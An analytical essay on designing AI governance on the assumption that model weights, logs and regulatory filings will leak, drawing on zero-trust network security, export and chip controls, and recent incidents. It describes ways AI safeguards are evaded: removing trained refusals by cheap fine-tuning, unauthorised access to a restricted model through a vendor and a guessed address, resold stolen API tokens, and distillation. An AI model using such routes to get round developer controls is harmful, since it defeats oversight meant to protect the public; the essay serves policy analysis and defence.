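# Designing AI governance on the assumption that weights, logs and filings will leak

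## Zero trust and assume breach in network security

In computer security, "assume breach" means designing and running a system on the premise that an attacker is already inside or soon will be, so its operators must limit the damage and prepare to recover. It is part of a wider approach called zero trust, in which no user, device or network location is trusted by default and the system checks each request for access. Both ideas developed around company and government networks. Applying assume breach to artificial intelligence would mean writing rules in the expectation that the files and records behind them will reach an adversary.

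A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. Logs are records of how people used a model or a computer, which companies keep for monitoring or investigation. Filings are documents a company gives a regulator, such as a risk assessment, a security plan or an incident report.

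### The perimeter and why it failed

The older approach to network security put the defence at the edge. A firewall between an organisation's private network and the internet let some traffic through and blocked the rest. Anyone who got past it, by logging in or breaking in, could then reach much of what lay inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that after a break-in nothing in such a network hinders "lateral movement", the intruder's progress from the first machine to others on the same network. It compares this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone near the gates is then considered safe. NIST calls the boarding area an implicit trust zone, a place where people and machines are trusted because of where they are or because somebody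 approved them earlier.

Engineers knew about this weakness from the start. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, trace the complaint to 1990, when Bill Cheswick described the gateway he had set up at AT&T as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". Firewalls spread anyway, largely because guarding one entry point was easier than configuring thousands of different machines properly. Then the firewalls themselves became hard to manage. Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at the drug company AstraZeneca, recalled 137,000 active addresses inside the company's perimeter in the 1990s, and a firewall with 2,500 undocumented rules. Business partners needed access from outside, employees needed to reach external systems, and more of the traffic was encrypted, so the firewall could inspect less of it.

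Insiders were a separate problem. In *No More Chewy Centers*, John Kindervag (2010) describes the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus and so had their customers' passwords. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed for his partners went on downloading reports until 2002. Because the passwords were genuine, the thieves didn't have to break through any network defenses. They took about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses. The bureaus never noticed the theft. One of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, discovered it after looking through its bills.

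### From the Jericho Forum to federal policy

The Jericho Forum ran the first organised campaign against relying on the network perimeter for security. Security chiefs at large companies such as Royal Mail and BP formed the group in 2003, and it was making its case publicly by 2004. It wanted to move protection from the edge of the network to the individual machine, file or service. In a 2007 list of "commandments", it held that every device must be able to maintain its own security policy on an untrusted network, and that security through obscurity is "a flawed assumption". It accepted that firewalls could still provide basic protection.

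One of the group's images was the cash box that sprays ink over the banknotes when a thief forces it open. The ink doesn't keep the thief out, but it makes the stolen notes worthless, and cash carriers that used it could use lighter vans. Jon Measham of Royal Mail drew the lesson for computer security in a 2001 paper, which, according to Spencer and Pizio, gave the movement the word "de-perimeterised". The image went further than most later writing on zero trust because it assumed the theft had succeeded, while later writers mostly turned to controlling access.

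Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, supplied the name "zero trust" in 2010. In his report, he told security staff to stop trusting "packets as if they were people" and to treat traffic on the internal network as suspiciously as traffic from the internet. This meant securing access to every resource wherever the request came from, giving users only the access their jobs required, and inspecting and logging all traffic. "People told me I was crazy," he recalled to The Japan Times (2021). Spencer and Pizio find little in the report that was new to anyone who had followed the Jericho Forum, which Kindervag credits in an endnote. They also think it made the past look more naive than it was, because Kindervag presented the chewy centre, which Cheswick had coined as a warning, as a motto that a generation had believed in. But the new name gave vendors a clear idea of what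 to sell, and that seems to have mattered a good deal.

The US government moved quickly to adopt zero trust after NIST published its architecture in August 2020. The following February, the National Security Agency, which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, recommended the approach for critical networks in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021). In May 2021 an executive order gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to draw up plans for adopting it. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST and 24 collaborators built from commercial technology. These examples are decent evidence that organisations can build such systems, but they don't measure how many break-ins the systems stop.

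The US military's zero trust strategy contains 152 activities. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (January 2026) introduces voluntary guides to the 91 that make up the "target" level. The primer describes zero trust as something that "augments" perimeter security, so organisations keep their firewalls but depend on them less. This fits what Rose and colleagues expected in 2020, that most organisations would run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security.

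### The four working principles

In 2021, the NSA described *assume breach* as operating as though "an adversary already has presence within the environment". Defenders deny requests unless a rule allows them, log and monitor every change, and prepare to assess damage and recover quickly. The January 2026 wording is nearly the same.

*Least privilege* means each person or program gets only the access a task requires. A clerk who only needs to read a file is not given permission to change or delete it.

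*Segmentation* divides a network into small zones, each behind its own gateway, so that an attacker who enters one zone does not automatically gain access to the next. When each zone contains only a single resource or a small group of them, engineers call it *micro-segmentation*.

*Continuous verification* means that the system keeps checking a user after login, for instance when the user asks for something new or starts behaving oddly. It can then demand a fresh login or cut the connection.

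### One request, and a stolen password

NIST's design separates deciding on access from enforcing the decision. A policy decision point evaluates each request, such as a human resources employee's attempt to open the staff database, and a policy enforcement point allows or blocks access accordingly. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by instructing the enforcement point. In one common arrangement, the enforcement point also has two parts: a software agent on the employee's laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database.

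1. The agent on the laptop takes the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine checks who is asking and what that person may use, whether the laptop is a known machine with up-to-date software, what the database's owners require (a second login factor, say), and any current reports of attacks. Some engines work through a list of conditions that must all hold. Others compute a score and compare it with a threshold set for that resource.
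3. The engine grants or denies the request and logs the decision.
4. If the answer is yes, the administrator sets up a path between the laptop's agent and the database's gateway, which may include a key for that session only.
5. Encrypted data flows. The administrator closes the path when the work is done, when the session times out or when an alert comes in.

Suppose a thief has the employee's password. On a traditional network, NSA observes, a valid user's credentials alone are often enough to get in. On this network, the thief gets no further than step 2 because the engine does not recognise their laptop. A required second factor would be another obstacle. The failed attempt also goes into the log, where defenders can find it.

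A more skilled thief takes over the employee's own laptop with malicious software, so both the user and the device pass the access checks. Least privilege still confines the thief to what the employee could open, so the thief can reach the staff database but not the finance system. Segmentation makes other targets hard to find, since a machine behind an enforcement point may not be visible to someone who has not passed through it.

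Continuous verification then monitors the pace of requests. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. If the number suddenly passes 100, or requests arrive in the middle of the night, the system can raise an alert. This works only if the engine keeps a history for each user, because an engine that judges every request in isolation can miss an attack that stays within the employee's role. Even with a history, a thief who took only 25 records a day would look much like the employee in NIST's example, and would have 500 records after twenty working days.

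Assume breach matters most once an intruder is using a compromised account, because defenders who expected this will have logs showing which records the account opened and a procedure for shutting it off. Some data will still have been taken. In its own version of this scenario, the NSA accepts that "a level of compromise occurs", but the damage is limited and the response comes sooner.

### What NIST assumes, and the limits it admits

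NIST assumes that the network is compromised, not that the data has already been taken, as the slogan "assume breach" might suggest. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a way of making accurate decisions about access "in the face of a network viewed as compromised", and they describe the architecture as "designed to prevent data breaches and limit internal lateral movement". The database is supposed to remain secure even though an attacker may be on the company's own network, visitors may bring in devices the company does not control, and an employee's local Wi-Fi may be monitored or tampered with.

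NSA sounds more pessimistic, since it calls a breach inevitable or likely to have happened already. It mostly recommends tighter access and closer monitoring, along with readiness to recover. It also says that encryption and digital rights management (software that restricts what a reader can do with a file) may limit the use of data an intruder has reached, which is about as close as it comes to making stolen data hard to use, like ink-stained banknotes.

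A zero trust network still has to trust some of its components. Under NIST's design, resources can communicate with each other only if the policy engine and the policy administrator allow it. An employee with the right to edit the engine's rules can change them without approval or make a mistake, and an intruder who controls the administrator can grant access that the policy would have denied. Rose and colleagues recommend careful configuration, monitoring, an audited log of every change, and keeping these components on a logically separate network. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. If an attack or an outage makes these components unreachable, the whole organisation may also stop working.

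NIST also acknowledges that someone with both the login and the laptop of a human-resources employee may still be able to open the staff database, because the account is meant to allow that. Attackers will therefore target the accounts that can reach what they want, so the protection is only as good as the limits on each account. A clerk's stolen account exposes one office's records if that is all the clerk can see, but if an administrator's job requires access to the entire database, that account exposes all of it, however refined the policy engine is.

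Running the system creates other weaknesses. The monitoring data needed for continuous verification is itself a target for attackers. Software agents that help manage the network may face weaker login checks than human administrators, and an attacker may be able to trick an agent into granting access. The NSA also says that staff grow tired of refusing access by default and always assuming an attack is under way, and that much of the benefit is lost once they relax.

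Rose and colleagues apply the tenets of zero trust to work inside an organisation or with its partners, and exclude anonymous public use. A company can require a registered customer to use a second login factor, but it has little control over the computer of an anonymous visitor to its public website.

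## What it means for an AI rule to assume a breach

### Three uses of "zero trust" in AI governance

Writers on AI governance have borrowed the phrase "zero trust" for at least three purposes, and only one of them concerns stolen secrets.

The *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, which the advocacy group Accountable Tech published in August 2023 with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is about distrust of AI companies themselves. The groups thought these companies were rushing unsafe products to market while lobbying in private against binding rules. In its summary, the AI Now Institute wrote that "blind trust in their benevolence is not an option". The groups wanted regulators to start by enforcing existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition. Instead of audit schemes that companies could steer, they wanted lawmakers to pass simple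 prohibitions, such as bans on predictive policing, social scoring, fully automated firing, and dominant cloud providers owning large commercial AI businesses. They also wanted companies to prove at each stage of development that a system is not harmful. They modeled this requirement on drug approval, in which about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market.

This partly resembles network security, since a company's past good conduct doesn't entitle it to new permission. But a company could meet all these demands and still have its weights stolen, which the framework doesn't address. The groups want the documentation for each approved system published in a federal database, which would leave less secret material to leak. But they also want outside auditors to have full access to companies' data, which would increase the number of people an adversary could steal it from.

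Businesses use the phrase "assume a breach" for controlling their own AI agents, programs that can issue a refund or resolve an IT ticket without a person approving each step. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) sorts agents into four ranks. An "intern" can only read data. A "junior" needs a person's approval for every action, and can be promoted after four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. Each agent has its own identity and a list of resources it may use, and staff must be able to stop it in under a second or cancel all its sessions. This is close to NIST's architecture, with software in place of the employee. Both work because the business runs the gateway to the data, so the business cannot control someone who runs a copy of the same model elsewhere.

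The remaining use concerns public rules that should still work after the secrets behind them have leaked. It has few advocates, and its parts come from separate writing on network security, export controls and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For example, a rule might require developers to block requests for help with cyberattacks. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the rule covers every user. If someone steals the weights, the rule no longer covers the thief, who may well be the kind of person it was meant to stop. Someone drafting the rule on the assumption of a breach would ask what else could restrain the thief.

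### How much the adversary has

"Assume breach" leaves open how much the adversary has taken, and the answer changes what a rule should require.

The mildest version, NIST's, assumes that an intruder is on the network but the weights are still safe. Keeping the weights secret is therefore still worthwhile, and the main job is to write a good security standard. Under that standard, the developer keeps the machines that hold the weights on a separate network segment, lets very few people copy the weights, and limits how fast data can leave, which slows a thief because weight files are large. Other AI rules can stay the same.

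Somebody may copy a model's weights without anyone noticing, as thieves did with the credit bureaus' reports. A duty that begins only when a company confirms a theft may therefore never take effect. The duty has to begin on suspicion, even though this will cause some false alarms, and investigators need logs that an intruder could not have edited. Developers also have reason to test a new model as a thief would run it, with the filters off and the trained refusals removed.

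The strongest version of the assumption is that the adversary already has the weights, the logs, and the security plan on file with the regulator. Confidentiality no longer helps, so a rule can act only on things outside the company, such as the chips a thief needs to run the model or the suppliers a thief would have to buy from. A company should also leave out of its filings anything it could not accept an adversary reading.

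The assumption that a secret has leaked is more useful for testing one rule at a time, by checking what the rule would still do, than as a forecast. As a forecast, total loss is too strong for most models at most times, and a company that truly believed it would stop protecting its secrets. The assumption can also differ between models. A developer might reasonably treat the weights of its next model as safe and those of a two-year-old model as lost.

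### The argument in four premises

The case for redesigning a rule around a leak is scattered over several literatures. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The secret is likely to leak while it still matters.
2. Nobody can undo the leak.
3. The rule works only while the secret holds.
4. Some other lever works without the secret, and can itself withstand attack.

If all four premises are true, regulators should shift effort from the rule to the other lever, or at least stop relying on the rule alone. But each premise can fail independently. A leak two years from now does little harm if by then anyone can download a better model. If the leak is reversible, it makes sense to invest in quick detection and response, as on an ordinary network. If the rule doesn't depend on the secret, it can stay as it is.

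Premise 4 is the easiest to forget. If there is no other means of control, or if the people who stole the weights could defeat it just as easily, a likely leak is a reason to guard the weights harder or reconsider building the model, rather than to give up on secrecy.

Past leaks are evidence about premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 depend more on how weights and rules work. Premise 4 depends on how well controls on computing power, or limits on what a stolen model can do, work in practice.

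### Can anyone undo a leak of weights?

Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed how much control a developer has over a model that stays on its own servers. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the company received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown about seven hours after the directive arrived. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

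Suppose someone had copied Fable's weights on June 11. The shutdown would have cut off all of Anthropic's customers, hundreds of millions of people by the company's account, but the copy would have kept running.

A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a defender can cancel a stolen password. Every use of the password passes through a system the defender controls, but a thief can run copied weights without contacting the developer, who then has no request to refuse and no log of what the thief is doing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point about models that developers publish on purpose, which nobody can recall once they are out.

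No stolen file can be retrieved, including staff records held under NIST's architecture. But a bank can make a stolen card number worthless by issuing a new one, whereas a developer who trains a new model leaves the stolen one working. A copied model is also more useful than a copied record, because it can keep doing new work for whoever runs it. The developer's later repairs to its safeguards never reach the copy.

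The premise is weaker in some cases. If the thief has taken only a login to a hosted model, the developer can cancel it. If the thief runs a stolen copy on rented machines, the cloud provider can close the account once somebody identifies it. A regulator can act against a company within its reach. Accountable Tech and its partners note that the US Federal Trade Commission has forced companies to delete algorithms trained on ill-gotten data. This works only if the holder is known and obeys, so it would not work against a foreign intelligence service. A stolen copy also loses value as better models appear.

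Engineers may eventually put a gateway inside the machine that runs the copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes systems that protect a model in a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Without the key, stolen encrypted weights would be about as useless as the Jericho Forum's ink-stained banknotes. However, most of these environments run on ordinary processors. Gomes cites an evaluation by Dong and Wang in which graphics chips, the usual hardware for AI, ran models about 12 times as fast. He considers the method practical so far only for smaller models, which are seldom the ones most worth stealing.

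### Which rules need the secret

An export control on model weights depends on secrecy more than almost any other rule. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created one in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), which restricted sending the weights of certain advanced closed models abroad. The threshold was 10^26 training operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight ones. Both exemptions make sense, because licensing achieves little when foreigners can already download the same model or a better one. By the same reasoning, the control on a covered model would have become pointless as soon as a thief posted its weights online. The bureau did prepare for theft by setting security conditions for storing the most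 advanced weights outside the United States, but such conditions help only before the weights are stolen.

The control on weights was never tested in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, decided that this announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The framework was therefore still legally in effect, though nobody was enforcing it. Commerce formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this included the export category for model weights.

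Safeguards at the developer's interface also don't cover stolen copies of a model. For Fable 5, Anthropic combined safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks with monitoring to catch people who got past them, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help with this. Before the launch, government bodies, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a general method for defeating them. These measures all concern people who reach the model through Anthropic, and nobody monitors a copy running on a thief's own machine.

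A copy of a model keeps the model's trained refusals, but they are easy to remove by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, and a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples are enough and the process takes minutes. European law has a gap here too, because someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing to qualify.

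The attack worked on Llama 2, which anyone could download, and also on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI. Gomes also concludes from this that restricting the release of weights does not fix the main weakness. Both models had the weakness, but only OpenAI could respond to an attack, because a company that hosts a model can inspect customers' training examples, refuse them, and switch off the altered model afterwards.

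A rule is more likely to still work after a leak if the thief needs something from someone else. Running a large model takes many chips, for example, and the government put its new controls on chips when it dropped the one on weights. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This would make it harder for those companies to run a stolen American model, as well as to train their own. The bureau's stated aim is to stop them from using American chips remotely for advanced AI, so the change is not evidence that it has adopted assume breach.

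Chip controls fail in other ways. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and notes that people can now run smaller models on consumer hardware. Controls built into the chips would also depend on secrets, such as the keys a chip uses to prove what it is running, though a manufacturer may be able to cancel a stolen key. Still, Gomes notes that export controls have worked reasonably well on physical goods that inspectors can trace, while they failed in the 1990s against strong encryption, which was code anyone could copy.

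Liability law can still apply after a model's weights leak, as long as there is someone to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product when a business supplies it, and treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A firm that sold a service built on a stolen model could presumably face claims for the harm it caused. The threat of such claims would do little to deter a criminal gang or a foreign army.

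DNA synthesis screening takes place even further from the model. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. The check is the same whether the customer had help from a hosted model, a stolen one or a textbook. But it covers only one kind of harm, and a determined customer can use a capable model to disguise the sequence or look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

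### Published models as a test

A quick test of whether a rule depends on secret weights is whether it restrains misuse of an open-weight model, since the adversary certainly has a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chip controls and DNA screening pass the test, within their limits, but a licence for exporting weights does not.

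Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sets out a full policy for models that are already public. Gomes's main worry is that most countries cannot train advanced models and depend on downloading them. By one count Gomes cites, only 30 countries have public cloud regions with graphics chips. If rich countries restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes argues, users and the risk will both move to suppliers and tools that nobody can audit. Gomes accepts that restrictions can still reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

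The evidence for this displacement is thin. Gomes points to the smuggled chips, and to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But the smugglers evaded controls on hardware, which is where Gomes wants enforcement, and the survey is about office workers. Neither is evidence of whether someone planning an attack becomes harder to watch when a developer keeps its weights private.

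Gomes would have new AI chips keep signed records of large training runs and check in with an authority at intervals, losing some capability if they failed to. The most powerful models would run only as registered copies, so that nobody could duplicate one unnoticed. Registration matters most for a stolen model, since it would be enforced on the chips running the copy. Older chips would work without these controls for years, and a thief would presumably choose those. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, in which governments accepted a long overlap between old and new. Such an overlap is easier to accept when the aim is to reduce total emissions than when it is to stop a single determined buyer of old chips. Gomes also recognises that governments could abuse the new chips to suppress research or cut off rivals, and would require several parties to agree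 before anyone could restrict one.

All this is about models that developers chose to publish, and the test can mislead when the model is stolen. A stolen model may be much stronger than any public one, so a measure that works for published models may not be enough. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) puts the best open-weight models about 15% behind closed ones in performance.

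Publication also gives regulators a time to act. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that companies developing open models, like other AI companies, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A developer can do that before release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A rule requiring this would pass the test because the published model would be safer. But a thief might take a model before the developer had finished this work, or take one that the developer never meant to release.

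Other rules fail the test for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. If so, published models fall outside the review only because officials set its scope that way. The review's findings on a closed model would still be useful after a theft, since officials would have some idea of what the thief could do.

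The test also understates the value of secrecy in one respect. Publication gives a model to everyone, but a theft may give it only to one government that has every reason not to share it. The safeguards at the developer's interface would then still restrain everyone else, including most of the criminals who might want to misuse the model. Defenders can, however, study a published model and prepare for what it can do, whereas an unnoticed theft gives them no warning.

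## How weights, access and know-how have leaked so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading AI model's weights. There is much more evidence of outsiders using models without authorization and of companies training their own models on a rival's answers. Training methods probably leak too, though this is hard to prove in any one case. So the assumption that secrets will leak while they still matter may be sounder for some kinds of secret than for others.

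### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, without the developer's controls. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from many countries, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, that still seems true of the leading developers. The closest to a confirmed case was at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for more than 10,000 business customers.

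On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. But on November 9 it said its investigation had found that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are the passwords and keys that programs use to log in, and the incomplete models were partly trained weights. By then intruders had broken in again, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

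These weights were probably not worth much, because they were unfinished and some customers use Fireworks for models that are public anyway. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the software company Notion, for instance, ran open-weight models there. The thieves may not have wanted the weights. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes a criminal group looking for access tokens to resell.

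Fireworks needed about a month, and help from an outside security firm, to learn that the intruders had reached weights. So when a developer announces a few days after a break-in that it has found no sign of stolen weights, that is only weak evidence that nobody took them.

### RAND's five security levels

Since outsiders can rarely observe a theft, they have to fall back on asking how hard one would be. The research institute RAND supplied the usual scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It grades a developer by the strongest attacker the developer could probably keep away from its weights:

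1. Level 1 stops amateurs.
2. Level 2 stops professional hackers who spend limited effort on any one target.
3. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and most insiders.
4. Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the states with the strongest hacking forces.
5. Level 5 stops the operations to which those states give top priority.

For each level, RAND describes measures that would probably be enough. It does not recommend a level for a company to aim for, because that depends on what the company is protecting and from whom.

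On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said that to improve, they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their work (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

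Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact grade, because an outsider can miss both defences and weaknesses that a company doesn't advertise. It matters less to whether a state could steal the weights, because Anthropic's own risk report in August 2026 had put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days (software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Faisal adds that Anthropic said this level of security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and thought no leading developer did better. RAND and Anthropic may disagree about whether the company is above or below level 3, but neither claims that it could keep out a determined state.

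There is some evidence that states capable of stealing the weights have tried. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes Anthropic's warning, in papers filed before its stock market listing, that "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by job applicants with false identities. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, but here Anthropic states that it has already been targeted. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices into zones with different access rules. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch its own employees.

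None of this is evidence that a spy reached the weights. A bug in a meeting room picks up conversation, which is more useful for stealing methods than for stealing weights.

### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but kept it from general release because it was so good at attacking software. In testing, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits. Anthropic offered the model only for defensive work, through Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) names Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners and counts around 40 additional organisations.

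A small group of outsiders was using the model the same day. They belonged to a private Discord channel where people collected information about unreleased models. Bloomberg, which broke the story on April 21, reported that they came in through an outside vendor's computing environment, and that one person who seems to have helped them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They found the model by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for others. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that knowledge of Anthropic's practices came from an earlier breach, in which hackers took information from Mercor, an AI training startup.

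The group kept using Mythos for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. They proved their access to the reporters with screenshots and a live demonstration. They said they were curious, and Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor. Bloomberg reported the rest, some of which must have come from the group itself.

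The group did not have the weights, so closing the route through the vendor would end its access. But Anthropic had withheld the model because of what users could do with it, and two weeks is a long time to have that access. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training had asked Mythos for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. A hostile group with the same access could have stockpiled exploits, and each would have kept working after the access ended until somebody fixed the flaw.

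The case also illustrates implicit trust. A contractor's access and a leaked naming pattern were enough together, though perhaps neither would have been enough alone. The Next Web attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor that held credentials. A hard-to-guess address is also a clear example of the obscurity that the Jericho Forum warned against.

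David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This seems right, and would apply to any restricted model that a company shares with dozens of organisations. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the Discord case, because the group had help from someone with a contractor's access, and a foreign service would have needed to find its own way in.

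Criminals steal companies' login tokens for commercial language models and resell the access, leaving the companies with the bill. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant call this "LLMjacking". Greig reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and of as much as $1 million at some organisations before they revoked the access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the reselling to others. This is a problem for any rule that requires developers to check who their customers are, even if every developer complies, because the person using the model may not be the customer.

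### Distillation

A company can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in anywhere, through a method called distillation. It opens accounts, sends the model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copier still needs a base model and chips to train on, and the copy may be weak on whatever the questions left out. The developer can close the accounts once it notices them, but the copier keeps the answers and owns the resulting model. Better protection for the weights would not prevent this, because the copier needs only the answers, which the developer sells.

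In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling the main American AI models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, which suggests that part of the transfer is ordinary trade.

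Distillation is common in the industry and is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can determine how much it has helped them, because that depends on how good their models would have been without it. The American and Chinese governments also have an interest in the answer. The House committee wants penalties for illicit extraction and support for an American alternative to Chinese models, while Chinese officials would presumably rather credit their own engineers. For writing rules, though, the size of the effect matters less than whether the practice is widespread, which it is if the three agencies are right about its scale.

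The House Homeland Security Committee also reports that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models. If some of those models were trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, abilities that an American company kept behind its interface are now, at least in part, in files that anyone can download. An export control on weights would not have prevented this, because Claude's and GPT's weights never crossed a border.

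### Training methods

RAND calls the remaining kind of secret "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips can do the work of about 2.8 times as many chips after a year (2^(12/8)).

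At that rate, a developer sixteen months behind on methods needs about four times as much computing power as the leader to train an equally good model. Stealing the leader's methods would remove that handicap. The example exaggerates the effect of theft, since researchers publish many of the improvements behind the estimate. Still, stolen methods let a rival get more out of the chips it already has, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on chip controls after other secrets have leaked.

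Methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and watch for a large file leaving. A method may fit in a sentence, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. It can leak when somebody talks at a conference or leaves a screen visible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence and staff lapses highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest, whereas stealing weights from a well-defended company takes considerable technical skill.

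RAND therefore proposes a separate set of five levels for insights, on top of those for weights. The main remedy is to divide the insights so that few people or machines hold all of them. A company can reach the lowest two levels with ordinary good practice. At the highest two, it would need shielded buildings and government-style vetting, and would have to restrict whom its researchers talk to and where they travel. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

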